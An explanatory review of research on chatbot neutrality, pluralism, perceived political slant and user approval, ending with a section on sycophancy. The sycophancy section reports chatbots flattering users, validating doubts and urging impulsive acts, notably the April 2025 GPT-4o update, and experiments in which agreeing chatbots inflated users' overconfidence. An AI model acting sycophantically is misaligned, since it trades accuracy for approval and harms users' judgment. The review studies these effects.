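*Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in real answers. Experts read short descriptions from eight chatbots on 30 sensitive topics in 15 countries and gave separate scores from 1 to 5 for neutral wording and balance (fair treatment of the relevant sides). Country averages for neutral wording mostly ranged from 3.75 to 4.69, but balance fell to 3.38 in Peru and 3.50 in France and India. On political extremism in France, several chatbots wrote calmly about the far right but said less about far-left movements, Islamist networks or overreach by the state. The prompts asked for brief paragraphs, so the chatbots had to leave something out, but their omissions made the answers less balanced.

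### When the facts favour one side

One STELA rule, meant to reconcile impartiality with accuracy, requires the chatbot to give several perspectives on social and political issues but to "clearly note if one side has a much stronger factual basis".

The second half of the rule guards against false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally credible when the evidence strongly favours one. If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, giving each side a paragraph of equal length could suggest that scientists are evenly split. Under the STELA rule, the chatbot can explain why some parents suspect a link, but it must also say that large studies have found none. The first half guards against the opposite mistake of leaving out a view because the evidence seems to be against it.

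Bergman and colleagues warn that human raters may find the rule hard to apply. It is phrased as a yes-or-no question, but the strength of evidence is a matter of degree, so two careful raters could disagree about whether evidence is "much stronger" or just "stronger".

The word "side" is also a problem, because a side usually makes several claims. Someone who wants less immigration may be wrong about how many crimes immigrants commit and still have other reasons. If the chatbot said that this side had the weaker factual basis, it would dismiss those reasons too. It would do better to correct only the claim about crime. The note would seldom apply to a question that is mainly about values, such as whether abortion is wrong.

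The rule also leaves open who judges the facts. During training, human raters or another model can do it, but in a conversation the chatbot has to judge for itself. STELA's rules on citations help a little, since they let users check the sources. Deferring to experts works well for vaccines, where medical bodies have published clear conclusions, but less well when the experts disagree.

### Can any answer be neutral?

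Fisher and colleagues argue that no chatbot can be completely neutral, for several reasons:

- Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares.
- The political spectrum has no neutral point, because the middle is a moderate position.
- Saying nothing helps whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody could confirm that a chatbot was neutral, since its effects are uncertain and nobody can fully know its developers' intentions.
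- Training data and human raters have biases. Because models generate text partly by chance, even one that was neutral on average would sometimes give a slanted answer.

The point about the middle is weaker than it looks, because a chatbot can describe several positions without recommending the moderate one, although it still has to choose which to describe. The point about tolerance is more convincing but less troubling. Fisher and colleagues concede that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept that such neutrality rests on values like tolerance, and most people who want an impartial chatbot would probably accept this.

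They don't conclude that developers should give up. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree and propose eight ways to approximate it, each with a cost:

| Approximation | What it involves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | Users get no help, even if they need to know their rights |
| Avoidance | It offers related facts without answering | It can frustrate users, and a bare fact can sound like an endorsement |
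| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Answers get long, and weak views can look as credible as strong ones |
| Output transparency | It gives a slanted answer and labels the slant | The slant can do harm despite the label |
| Uniform neutrality | It answers all users alike and treats comparable topics alike | It ignores users' circumstances, and everyone may get the same slant |
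| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own leanings | It can reinforce people's biases |
| System transparency | Developers publish the model's political leanings | Users who know about a bias can still be swayed by it |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among chatbots with different leanings | Contradictory answers can confuse people, and some chatbots may spread misinformation |

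Some of these are neutral only in a very loose sense. A chatbot that mirrors its users gives conservatives and progressives different answers, which is probably not what most people mean when they ask for impartiality.

Fisher and colleagues also sketch a decision tree for choosing among the approximations. A question about where to vote gets a direct answer. A question about gun control gets several views, because a chatbot can cover the common ones. "Who is the best president?" has too many possible answers, so the chatbot gives partial information or avoids the question. They admit that the tree is hard to apply to the question of whether human activity causes climate change, because the result depends on whether the developer considers the facts contested.

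Their tests of models from 2024 and early 2025 show that a chatbot can be too ready to list several views, even on basic rights. GPT-4o gave several views on 99% of political opinion questions, as the researchers wanted. They wanted direct answers to questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave one only 8% of the time and offered several views 69% of the time. These percentages are rough because GPT-4o labelled the answers, and a small human check found 75% agreement. The researchers also decided themselves which questions were settled.

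### Covering the range of reasonable opinion

Reasonable pluralism is closely related to what *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls Overton pluralism. An answer is Overton-pluralistic if it includes every reasonable view on the question. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.

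Sorensen and colleagues count a view as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Under the second criterion, the belief that vaccines cause autism could count as reasonable if a quarter of the public held it, however poor the evidence. Sorensen and colleagues recognise the risk of false balance and suggest that a chatbot state the support or certainty for each view, although they noted in 2024 that models were bad at this. The chatbot would need to report these separately, since a popular view can have little evidence behind it.

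Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the idea into a score. They recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each of them three of 60 questions. For each question, participants wrote down their own view, rated how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers used the votes to sort people into opinion groups, much as Polis does. An answer covers a group's viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4 out of 5. The score for one answer is

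coverage = viewpoints covered / all viewpoints found,

and a model's overall score is its average coverage across the questions.

On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered only two of them, the demand for stricter laws (held by about 61% of participants) and a mixed position (held by about 5%), so it scored 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the share of participants who hold it, which gives o4-mini about 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the six viewpoints.

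Across all 60 questions, the eight models averaged 0.39. A hypothetical model that covered everything any of them covered would score only 0.69. The researchers also used a model to predict how people would rate three newer systems, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the political questions. None of the three scored as high as o4-mini.

These low scores don't necessarily mean the answers were bad. About 60 people answered each question, so a viewpoint could belong to very few of them. On universal basic income, one of the six viewpoints seems to have belonged to a single person, yet it counted as much in the unweighted score as the most popular one. The researchers found 19 viewpoints on firing government workers, and an answer that represented them all would be too long for most readers.

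The score also doesn't penalize an answer for including views that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, recommend pairing coverage with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people support. They also want researchers to say who supplied and validated the list of views. If an answer covers four of six supported views and adds four invented ones, its coverage is 4/6, or 0.67, but its validity is 4/8, or 0.5. Reporting validity would therefore expose padding, but a false belief that many people hold would still count toward both scores. An answer that covers the range of opinion still needs something like the STELA note about evidence.

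Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared models' coverage of viewpoints with ratings of political slant from an earlier study. People had tended to judge the models that covered more viewpoints as more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. With only seven models, this correlation could easily be chance, but it is plausible because a bland answer can seem neutral while representing hardly anyone's views.

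*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports that models covered fewer views when users revealed their beliefs.

### Should the minimum wage go up?

A question about raising the US minimum wage involves both facts and values, and it needs some context. Much of the evidence comes from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that supplies economic estimates to Congress. The CBO estimated that if the federal minimum rose to $17 an hour by July 2029, more than 18 million people could earn more and about 700,000 could lose their jobs (Maurer, 2024, *Minimum Wage Proposal Would Reduce Poverty but Cost Jobs, CBO Says*).

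| Part of the question | Kind | What a chatbot can say |
|---|---|---|
| Would low-paid workers earn more? | Fact | Yes, if they keep their jobs and hours |
| Would people lose jobs? | Disputed fact | The CBO expects losses, but the size is uncertain |
| Do the pay rises justify the job losses? | Value | People can agree on the figures and still disagree |
| Should the government set wages at all? | Value | Some object on principle, whatever the effects |
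| How large an increase, by when and where? | Context | The effects depend on the proposal, and many states already require more than the federal minimum |

The estimates are uncertain. In 2019, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) forecast that a $15 minimum wage by 2025 would reduce both employment and the number of people in poverty by 1.3 million. In 2021, it estimated that another proposal to reach $15 by 2025 would reduce employment by 1.4 million and the number of people in poverty by 0.9 million. "Raise the minimum wage" can also refer to different policies. The CBO's *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income* lets users compare targets from $12 to $17.

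Neither side has a much stronger factual basis overall, because the CBO's figures support the main claim of each. The STELA note would apply only to a more extreme claim, for instance that a higher minimum would raise nobody's pay. The rules still leave room for quite different answers. One possible answer puts equal space first:

> Supporters say a higher minimum wage would raise pay for millions of people and reduce poverty. Opponents say it would eliminate jobs and raise prices. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2023 that a $17 federal minimum by 2029 could raise pay for more than 18 million people and put about 700,000 out of work. Whether the higher pay is worth the job losses depends on your priorities.

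Another puts accuracy and context first:

> It depends on the size of the increase and where you live, because many states already require more than the federal minimum. The clearest effect is higher pay for low-wage workers who keep their jobs. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a $17 federal minimum by 2029 could raise pay for more than 18 million people. Its estimate that about 700,000 people would lose work is less certain, because economists disagree about how employers would respond. In its 2021 estimate for a $15 minimum, young and less educated people made up a disproportionate share of those losing work. The estimates favour an increase if you care most about the total pay of low-wage workers, but they are a reason for caution if your main concern is people who already struggle to find work.

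Neither answer gives an opinion or uses loaded words. The equal-space answer is quick to read and gives each side one sentence, but it presents the pay rises and the job losses as equally certain. The contextual answer distinguishes how certain each is and shows how the conclusion depends on a person's values. But an opponent of the increase could fairly complain that it casts doubt only on the job losses. It should present the 18 million figure as a forecast too, since that figure depends on how fast wages would have risen anyway.

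The answer that gives each side equal space is probably good enough for someone who asks in passing. But when one side's claims are much more certain than the other's, equal space would mislead people, so the contextual answer is better.

### Is context a slant of its own?

Someone could object that a chatbot that adds context is just arguing in a more respectable way. The debate over the CBO's reports gives this objection some force, because two groups each supplied relevant context but chose context that helped their own case. The Economic Policy Institute's *Low-wage workers will see huge gains from minimum wage hike, CBO finds* opened its account of the 2019 report with the benefits and promised "good reasons" to doubt the forecast of job losses. The American Action Forum, writing about the 2021 report, stressed "substantial drawbacks" and added that the economy was in a fragile recovery.

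Even the order of two facts can favour a side. Connecticut Public (2021) put the pay rises for 17 million people before the 1.4 million lost jobs in its story on the 2021 report, while Law360 put the lost jobs first. On this view, a chatbot should keep its answer short and let users ask for more.

But writing a short answer also means choosing what to leave out. Law360's headline mentioned only the job losses, so it was more slanted than the longer sentence below it, which also mentioned the pay rises. Dragomir and colleagues count one-sided omissions against an answer's balance for the same reason. When they asked chatbots about Romania's healthcare, the answers described staff shortages and low spending in neutral language. But the answers largely left out the hospital fires and corruption cases behind much of the public's distrust, an omission that probably favoured the health ministry.

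So a chatbot can't avoid slant by giving a shorter answer. One test for each possible addition is whether a reader would believe something false without it, and whether an informed person on either side would feel misled if it were left out. In the minimum-wage answer, the uncertainty about job losses and the uncertainty about pay rises both pass this test. A fast-food chief executive's pay probably doesn't, although some supporters of a higher minimum wage would want it included.

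People will still disagree about borderline cases. Maximum equal approval means seeking the answer that opposing sides approve of most equally. Under this approach, people's reactions would help settle which context to include, but they could not show whether the answer is accurate, because both sides may share the same mistaken belief.

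## Do people approve of balanced answers when they see them?

People who say they want an impartial chatbot may not like impartial answers when they read them. Researchers can test this by showing the same answers to people on opposite sides of an issue and comparing their ratings. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes using such ratings to define neutrality.

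Stray first rejects two other definitions. One is that a neutral chatbot never changes anybody's mind. Developers could train a chatbot to have no effect on how people vote, but it would have to hide good arguments from anyone they might persuade. The other is that a neutral chatbot just presents the facts, but a writer can mislead people with only true statements by choosing which ones to include.

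Stray's own definition borrows from Wikipedia, whose editors aim for articles that all the main parties to a dispute accept as accurate accounts of their views, even if the parties still disagree with one another. Under this definition, which Stray calls maximum equal approval, a chatbot should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage of each side saying so.

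### The definition in two steps

Stray and four colleagues defined the idea precisely in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested it in a large survey, and released the data as PARETO. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the two sides' approval of an answer. The first step is to discard any answer if another gets more approval from one side and at least as much from the other. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. Among them, switching to an answer that one side prefers always lowers the other side's approval.

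The second step is to choose, from the answers on the frontier, the one with the smallest value of

|*s*₁ − *s*₂|.

The first step is necessary because even an answer that insulted everybody would probably get about the same approval rating from both sides.

The researchers justify the standard by arguing that the purpose of neutrality is to keep both sides trusting the same source, an idea they take from work on mediation. They accept that there is also a place for chatbots that argue for a cause.

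Equal approval gives both sides the same weight even if one is much larger or more powerful. The researchers reply that minorities are often the weaker side, so equal weight helps them, and that people also dispute which side has more power. Equal weight is a reasonable default, but their reply doesn't cover a side that is both small and powerful, such as an industry resisting regulation.

### How the researchers tested it

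The researchers chose 20 issues that depend mainly on values, including abortion, gun control, deportation and school vouchers. For each issue, they adapted a question from established opinion surveys that divides people into two sides. They assigned participants to a side by their answer rather than their party, so someone who voted Republican but approved of labour unions counted as liberal on that issue. Most participants held a mix of liberal and conservative positions.

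The researchers then collected ten prompts for each issue, nearly all from Reddit posts. The prompts ranged from neutral questions, such as "What are your opinions on gun control?", to ones strongly charged in either direction, such as "Why isn't affirmative action racist?"

Each of the 200 prompts received eight answers, for 1,600 in all. Five of the eight were default answers, where the researchers asked only for 150 words with light formatting. These came from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

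GPT-5.4 wrote the other three answers. Two argued for opposite sides and stated their arguments as facts. The third, a balanced answer, condensed those two arguments into paragraphs of equal length. It opened by addressing the question and closed with the trade-offs, without taking a side. The researchers put the "for" paragraph first in half of the balanced answers so that the order would not favour either side.

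Researchers recruited 7,434 Americans online, aiming for 45% conservatives, 40% liberals and 15% moderates. Each participant gave their position on four issues and read one answer on each issue, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated how far they agreed with seven statements about each answer, such as "This AI response is fair", which produced 208,152 ratings.

The main results use the statement "I approve of this AI response". This is looser than Stray's original question, because someone can admit that an answer fairly includes their view and still disapprove of it. The researchers also asked about fairness and inclusion and found a similar overall pattern.

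The researchers spread this large total over many answers, so on average about 19 people read each answer and about 186 read each type of answer on each issue. The data can therefore show whether, for example, balanced answers about abortion did better than Claude's default ones, but they provide little evidence about any individual answer.

### What both sides approved of

The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree". A score of 0.68 is therefore slightly below "agree" and does not mean that 68% of people approved. The table gives the averages across all 20 issues, and its last column applies the first step of the definition to them.

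| Type of answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 | Yes |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Conservative argument (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | Yes |
| Liberal argument (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 | Yes |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 | No |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.10 | No |
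| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 | No |

Grok's default answers and the balanced answers both have a gap of 0.01. But both sides rated the balanced answers about 0.08 higher, so Grok's are not on the frontier. Of the five types of answer on the frontier, the balanced one has the smallest gap and so comes closest to maximum equal approval.

The choice of formula makes little difference here. Multiplying the two averages, much as group-aware consensus multiplies agreement rates in a Polis vote, also puts the balanced answers first, at 0.47, and Claude's default answers second, at 0.45.

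The researchers applied the definition to each issue separately. Balanced answers, written as two paragraphs of equal length, were on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and came closest to maximum equal approval on 12. On the other eight, a default answer from GPT, Gemini or Claude came closest.

On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers reached 0.70 with both on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech. This was harder on abortion and healthcare. Stray had suggested that on one of the most divisive questions, whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, even the best possible answer might win over only 20% of each side. His reason was the hostile media effect, the tendency of people with strong views to see even careful coverage as biased against them. PARETO doesn't test that prediction because it covers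 only American domestic issues.

Four of the five models' default answers did better with liberals than with conservatives. Grok's did equally well with both on average, but only because its leanings on different issues cancelled out. Its answers did better with liberals on abortion and affirmative action, and with conservatives on deportation and taxing the wealthy. A developer who checked only the average could mistake Grok's answers for neutral ones.

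### How much does balance cost?

On most issues, conservatives and liberals each gave their highest average score to the one-sided answer that favoured their own view, conservatives on 17 of the 20 and liberals on 14. The researchers treat the drop from that score to the balanced answer's score as the downside of balance, since it suggests how tempted people would be to switch to a chatbot that agrees with them.

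On average, people approved of balanced answers slightly less than arguments for their own side. Approval fell from 0.74 to 0.68 among conservatives and from 0.75 to 0.69 among liberals, or by about 8% in each case. Both groups rated the balanced answers 0.21 higher than the other side's argument, a much larger difference.

Developers would learn more from comparing balanced answers with the ones their chatbots already give. If OpenAI replaced GPT-5.4's default answers with the balanced ones, approval would fall by about 0.03 on the liberal side and rise by about 0.08 on the conservative side. Such a small drop would probably lead few liberals to stop using the chatbot.

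On some issues, though, the balanced answer did worse than the average suggests. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the conservative argument. On moving money from the police to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. The researchers attribute the lower approval to the presence of the opposing case, because each side got a paragraph of the same length. Someone who believes that abortion kills a child may find a paragraph defending abortion offensive, however fairly the chatbot presents the case against it. More careful balancing probably wouldn't help much with such readers.

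The ratings of fairness are harder to interpret. Participants' agreement that the answer was fair fell by no more than 2% on average when a balanced answer replaced one that argued only for their side. The researchers present this as further evidence that balanced answers lose little approval. But it also means that people found a one-sided argument for their own side, stated as fact, at least as fair as an answer that gave both sides. A developer therefore can't tell whether an answer is fair by asking only the people it agrees with. Maximum equal approval avoids this problem because it requires ratings from both sides.

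The researchers expect that ratings from both sides would also make answers more accurate, because each side would object to misleading claims by the other. That is plausible, but they haven't tested it, and they chose issues that don't depend mainly on facts.

### Charged questions and written complaints

Answers to politically or emotionally charged prompts received significantly lower ratings than answers to neutral ones, especially when they were the models' default answers. Many real questions are charged, such as the Reddit prompt that asks how a $15 minimum wage "benefit[s] anyone". A chatbot that lists only the benefits answers the question but may seem to be arguing with the user, while one that adds the costs may seem to be dodging the question. Surveys that ask chatbots only neutral questions will overstate how highly people rate their answers.

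Participants also explained in writing what they liked or disliked, and the researchers used a language model to label the comments that came with very high or very low ratings. Participants strongly disliked 4% of the balanced answers they read, compared with 7% of the default answers and 14% of the one-sided ones. They strongly liked 42% of the balanced answers, 37% of the default answers and 34% of the one-sided ones.

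False balance came up in 10% of the complaints about balanced answers and 6% of those about default answers. The 10% is only about 15 comments, because so few people strongly disliked the balanced answers. One participant wrote of a balanced answer, "There is no place for school vouchers, period." False balance is a bigger worry for questions of fact, which PARETO mostly left out.

Other complaints were more common. Of the people who strongly disliked a balanced answer, 45% said it oversimplified the issue, 22% that it ignored important context, 20% that it was unclear, and 12% that it lacked evidence. The STELA participants had complained about the same things. A 150-word answer that must give each side a paragraph has little room for causes, exceptions or sources, so a longer balanced answer might score higher. But it might also bore people, since clarity and conciseness were among the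 most common reasons for liking an answer of any type.

Another 45% of the people who strongly disliked a balanced answer called it one-sided, although it gave each side the same amount of space. Some of them may have thought the model had chosen weak arguments for their side. Others may have experienced the hostile media effect, the tendency of partisans to see balanced coverage as biased against them.

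### Do people see ordinary answers as slanted?

In another large study, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford asked Americans whether chatbots' answers favoured one party. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans then made 180,126 evaluations, comparing the answers in pairs without knowing which models had written them.

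Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that both Democrats and Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a larger slant than Democrats did, and saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in those of seven. People saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, four times as much as in Google's, which seemed the least slanted.

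Democrats saw the slant too, though they had no obvious reason to imagine a bias in their own favour. This makes the hostile media effect a weaker explanation than it would have been if only Republicans had seen the slant.

One of the questions was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. The answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba included the claim that abolition "promotes fairness", but nothing about victims' families or whether executions deter crime. People saw this answer as left-leaning. The answer from a Google model that the researchers had instructed to be neutral included strong arguments from both sides and the fact that the states were divided.

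The same instruction made answers from many other models seem less biased too. People rated these answers higher in quality, trusted them more, and were more willing to use the model that had written them. Republicans perceived the largest reduction in slant, which is unsurprising because the default answers had leaned away from their views. This is encouraging for developers because adding an instruction is much cheaper than retraining a model.

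But the neutral answers also used words such as "complex", "careful" and "balance" more often, so people may have been responding partly to this vocabulary, which an answer can use without explaining why an issue is complex.

The team repeated the survey with models released by late summer 2025. Hall writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that every major model except Gemini again leaned noticeably left, and that Grok now seemed the most slanted. PARETO tested a later version of Grok and found no overall lean. The studies measured different things, but model rankings can also go out of date within months.

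The Washington Post later put the team's questions to newer models (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter checked whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90%. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. The Post had limited answers to 30 words, and Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more space for context. The limit probably made one-sided answers more common, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini had the same limit.

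### Do people prefer neutral answers to agreeable ones?

In the survey data Hall uses, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers that seemed unslanted much higher in quality than answers that seemed slanted either way. Hall concludes that Americans, on the whole, do not want chatbots that echo their political views. The PARETO researchers draw a weaker conclusion from their own data, in which people liked answers that argued for their own side slightly more than balanced ones.

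The difference most likely comes from how the researchers identified slanted answers. Hall and his colleagues relied on participants' perceptions. PARETO participants found one-sided answers in their favour at least as fair as balanced ones, and if Hall's participants were similar, some of the answers they saw as unslanted actually favoured their side. People may also be reluctant to call an answer slanted if they like it. The PARETO researchers avoided this problem by deciding in advance which side each argument would take.

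PARETO is therefore the better guide to whether people prefer balanced answers to ones that agree with them, and on average they don't quite. But both studies support the more modest claim that most people, including many with strong views, like balanced answers, and that answers favouring the other side are much less popular.

### Rating somebody else's question

PARETO participants read a question that a stranger had written, imagined that an AI had given the answer, and couldn't ask follow-up questions. This is the study's main limitation as a guide to what users want.

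Someone who types "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" may have just lost a job to another candidate, or may want arguments to use against a relative. They might find a balanced answer frustrating. PARETO participants had no such stake in the exchange and were closer to judges than users. They also rated the answer on fairness and bias, which may have encouraged them to reward balance. The downside of balance could therefore be larger than 8% for people who ask their own questions. Researchers could partly check this in the released data by looking only at participants whose position matched the slant of the prompt.

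In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people prepared for an online discussion by talking to a chatbot that agreed with them, opposed them or gave a balanced view. Average trust was 5.49 for the balanced chatbot, 5.17 for the one that agreed and 4.56 for the one that opposed them. People clearly trusted the balanced and agreeing chatbots more than the opposing one. The balanced and agreeing groups had only about 19 and 17 people, so the difference between their averages could easily be chance.

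This roughly matches the PARETO pattern, without the small advantage for agreement. Many people who talked to the balanced chatbot also described it as friendly, informative and supportive of their existing views. Perhaps they remembered the half of each answer they agreed with. If so, a balanced chatbot can satisfy people partly because they don't take much notice of the other side.

*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) covers people who used a chatbot to compare political parties before voting. Most found its comparisons balanced, while 9.9% thought it presented certain parties somewhat more positively and 1.6% much more positively. In interviews, nobody could recall an example of bias. But one person who had no experience with such chatbots and a negative attitude to AI trusted this one because it seemed competent. Users who trust a chatbot for its professional tone are unlikely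 to notice if it leaves out a party's best argument.

Political subjects do not seem to make people distrust a chatbot's answers in general. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people rated answers to political questions about 0.3 points more trustworthy than answers to other questions, after the researchers controlled for citations, age, education and political views. This doesn't show why people rated the political answers higher, or whether those answers were balanced.

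Trust also depends on what people believe about the chatbot. *When AI is (not) in your camp* reports five studies with 3,293 people in the United States and Germany, in which conservatives trusted chatbots more if they saw them as conservative, and liberals trusted them more if they saw them as liberal. PARETO participants didn't know which model had written an answer, so this kind of trust couldn't affect their ratings. Real users know which chatbot they are using, and some chose it for its politics.

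## When do people prefer answers that confirm their beliefs?

People in the PARETO survey approved only slightly more of arguments for their own side than of balanced answers, but they were reading replies to someone else's question. In other experiments, people who talked to chatbots about their own opinions and quarrels usually preferred a chatbot that agreed with them to one that argued with them.

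Belief validation means confirming what the user already thinks. This can be appropriate. If a user says that women in the United States earn less than men on average, a chatbot should agree, because this is true. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate. A sycophantic chatbot might agree both with a user who says discrimination explains the whole pay gap and with one who says it explains none of it.

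### How ratings can reward agreement

Developers don't have to want sycophancy to get it. Training on human ratings can produce it in four steps:

1. A user mentions an opinion while asking a question, and the chatbot writes two answers that are equally clear and accurate. One is more agreeable.
2. Raters pick the agreeable answer slightly more often, say 55 times in 100.
3. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, and it scores the agreeable answer about 0.2 higher. The data contain no record of why the raters chose as they did.
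4. Reinforcement learning then makes the chatbot agree more often, including with users who are wrong.

Raters often have a good reason to prefer answers that agree with the user, because the user is right. But Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that a model trained on many such cases may still learn that agreement in general earns a reward.

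An early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), analysed ratings that Anthropic had collected to make its models more helpful. It described each pair of answers by 23 features and used these to predict which answer people had preferred. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

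Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta looked at three datasets and separated claims that deserve agreement from claims that don't. They used a language model to grade how agreeable each answer was. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the more agreeable answer was preferred, minus the percentage in which the less agreeable one was.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Contested factual claims | Contested moral or personal claims | Refuted moral or personal claims |
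|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 | +7.8 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers, as if they had asked the question | +10.6 | +9.8 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +1.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and in all three datasets the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say that human raters teach models to flatter. That seems right for questions in general, but the preference was stronger, at least in the two older datasets, on contested moral claims, which are closer to questions about abortion or policing.

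Replacing raters with written principles doesn't necessarily prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn values such as empathy and social harmony into scoring criteria, then trained a small model on the scores. The small model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the criteria emphasised a value than when they played it down. The researchers deliberately picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. Still, a rule such as STELA's ban on minimising the user's feelings could reward sycophancy if a judge applied it carelessly.

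### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

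OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.5. The frank answer wins on the main signal alone. If the developer adds the feedback score at half weight, the flattering answer wins by 1.05 to 1.0, even though the main scores haven't changed.

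OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The company had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

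The case is better evidence that user approval can hide sycophancy than that the thumbs-up button caused it. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and changes to memory, and OpenAI's explanation was an early assessment of how they had worked together. People can also enjoy one agreeable answer and still object to a chatbot that agrees with everything. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* recounts that within days of the release, users and researchers were reporting that the model had become unusually agreeable.

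### Talking to a chatbot that agrees

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, was still a preprint in January 2026. It reports three experiments on political conversations with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the set-up in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot that validated their view, some with one that questioned it, and some with the default model. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

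People consistently preferred the chatbots that agreed with them and chose to talk to those over the ones that disagreed. They also saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both to take a side.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues found the same thing with personal advice in three experiments with 2,405 Americans, published in *Science* in March 2026 as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. A version released in 2025 had 1,604 participants. In two of the three experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

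After the live conversations, people whose chatbot had taken their side rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Participants often described the chatbots that agreed with them as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) describes a more recent experiment in which 200 Americans discussed milder topics: content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Each person talked to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, which were the ordinary model, a mildly sycophantic one, a strongly sycophantic one, and one told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. In a separate test, simulated users pressed the models to accept wrong answers. The accuracy-first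 version ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, against 60% for the ordinary model and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one.

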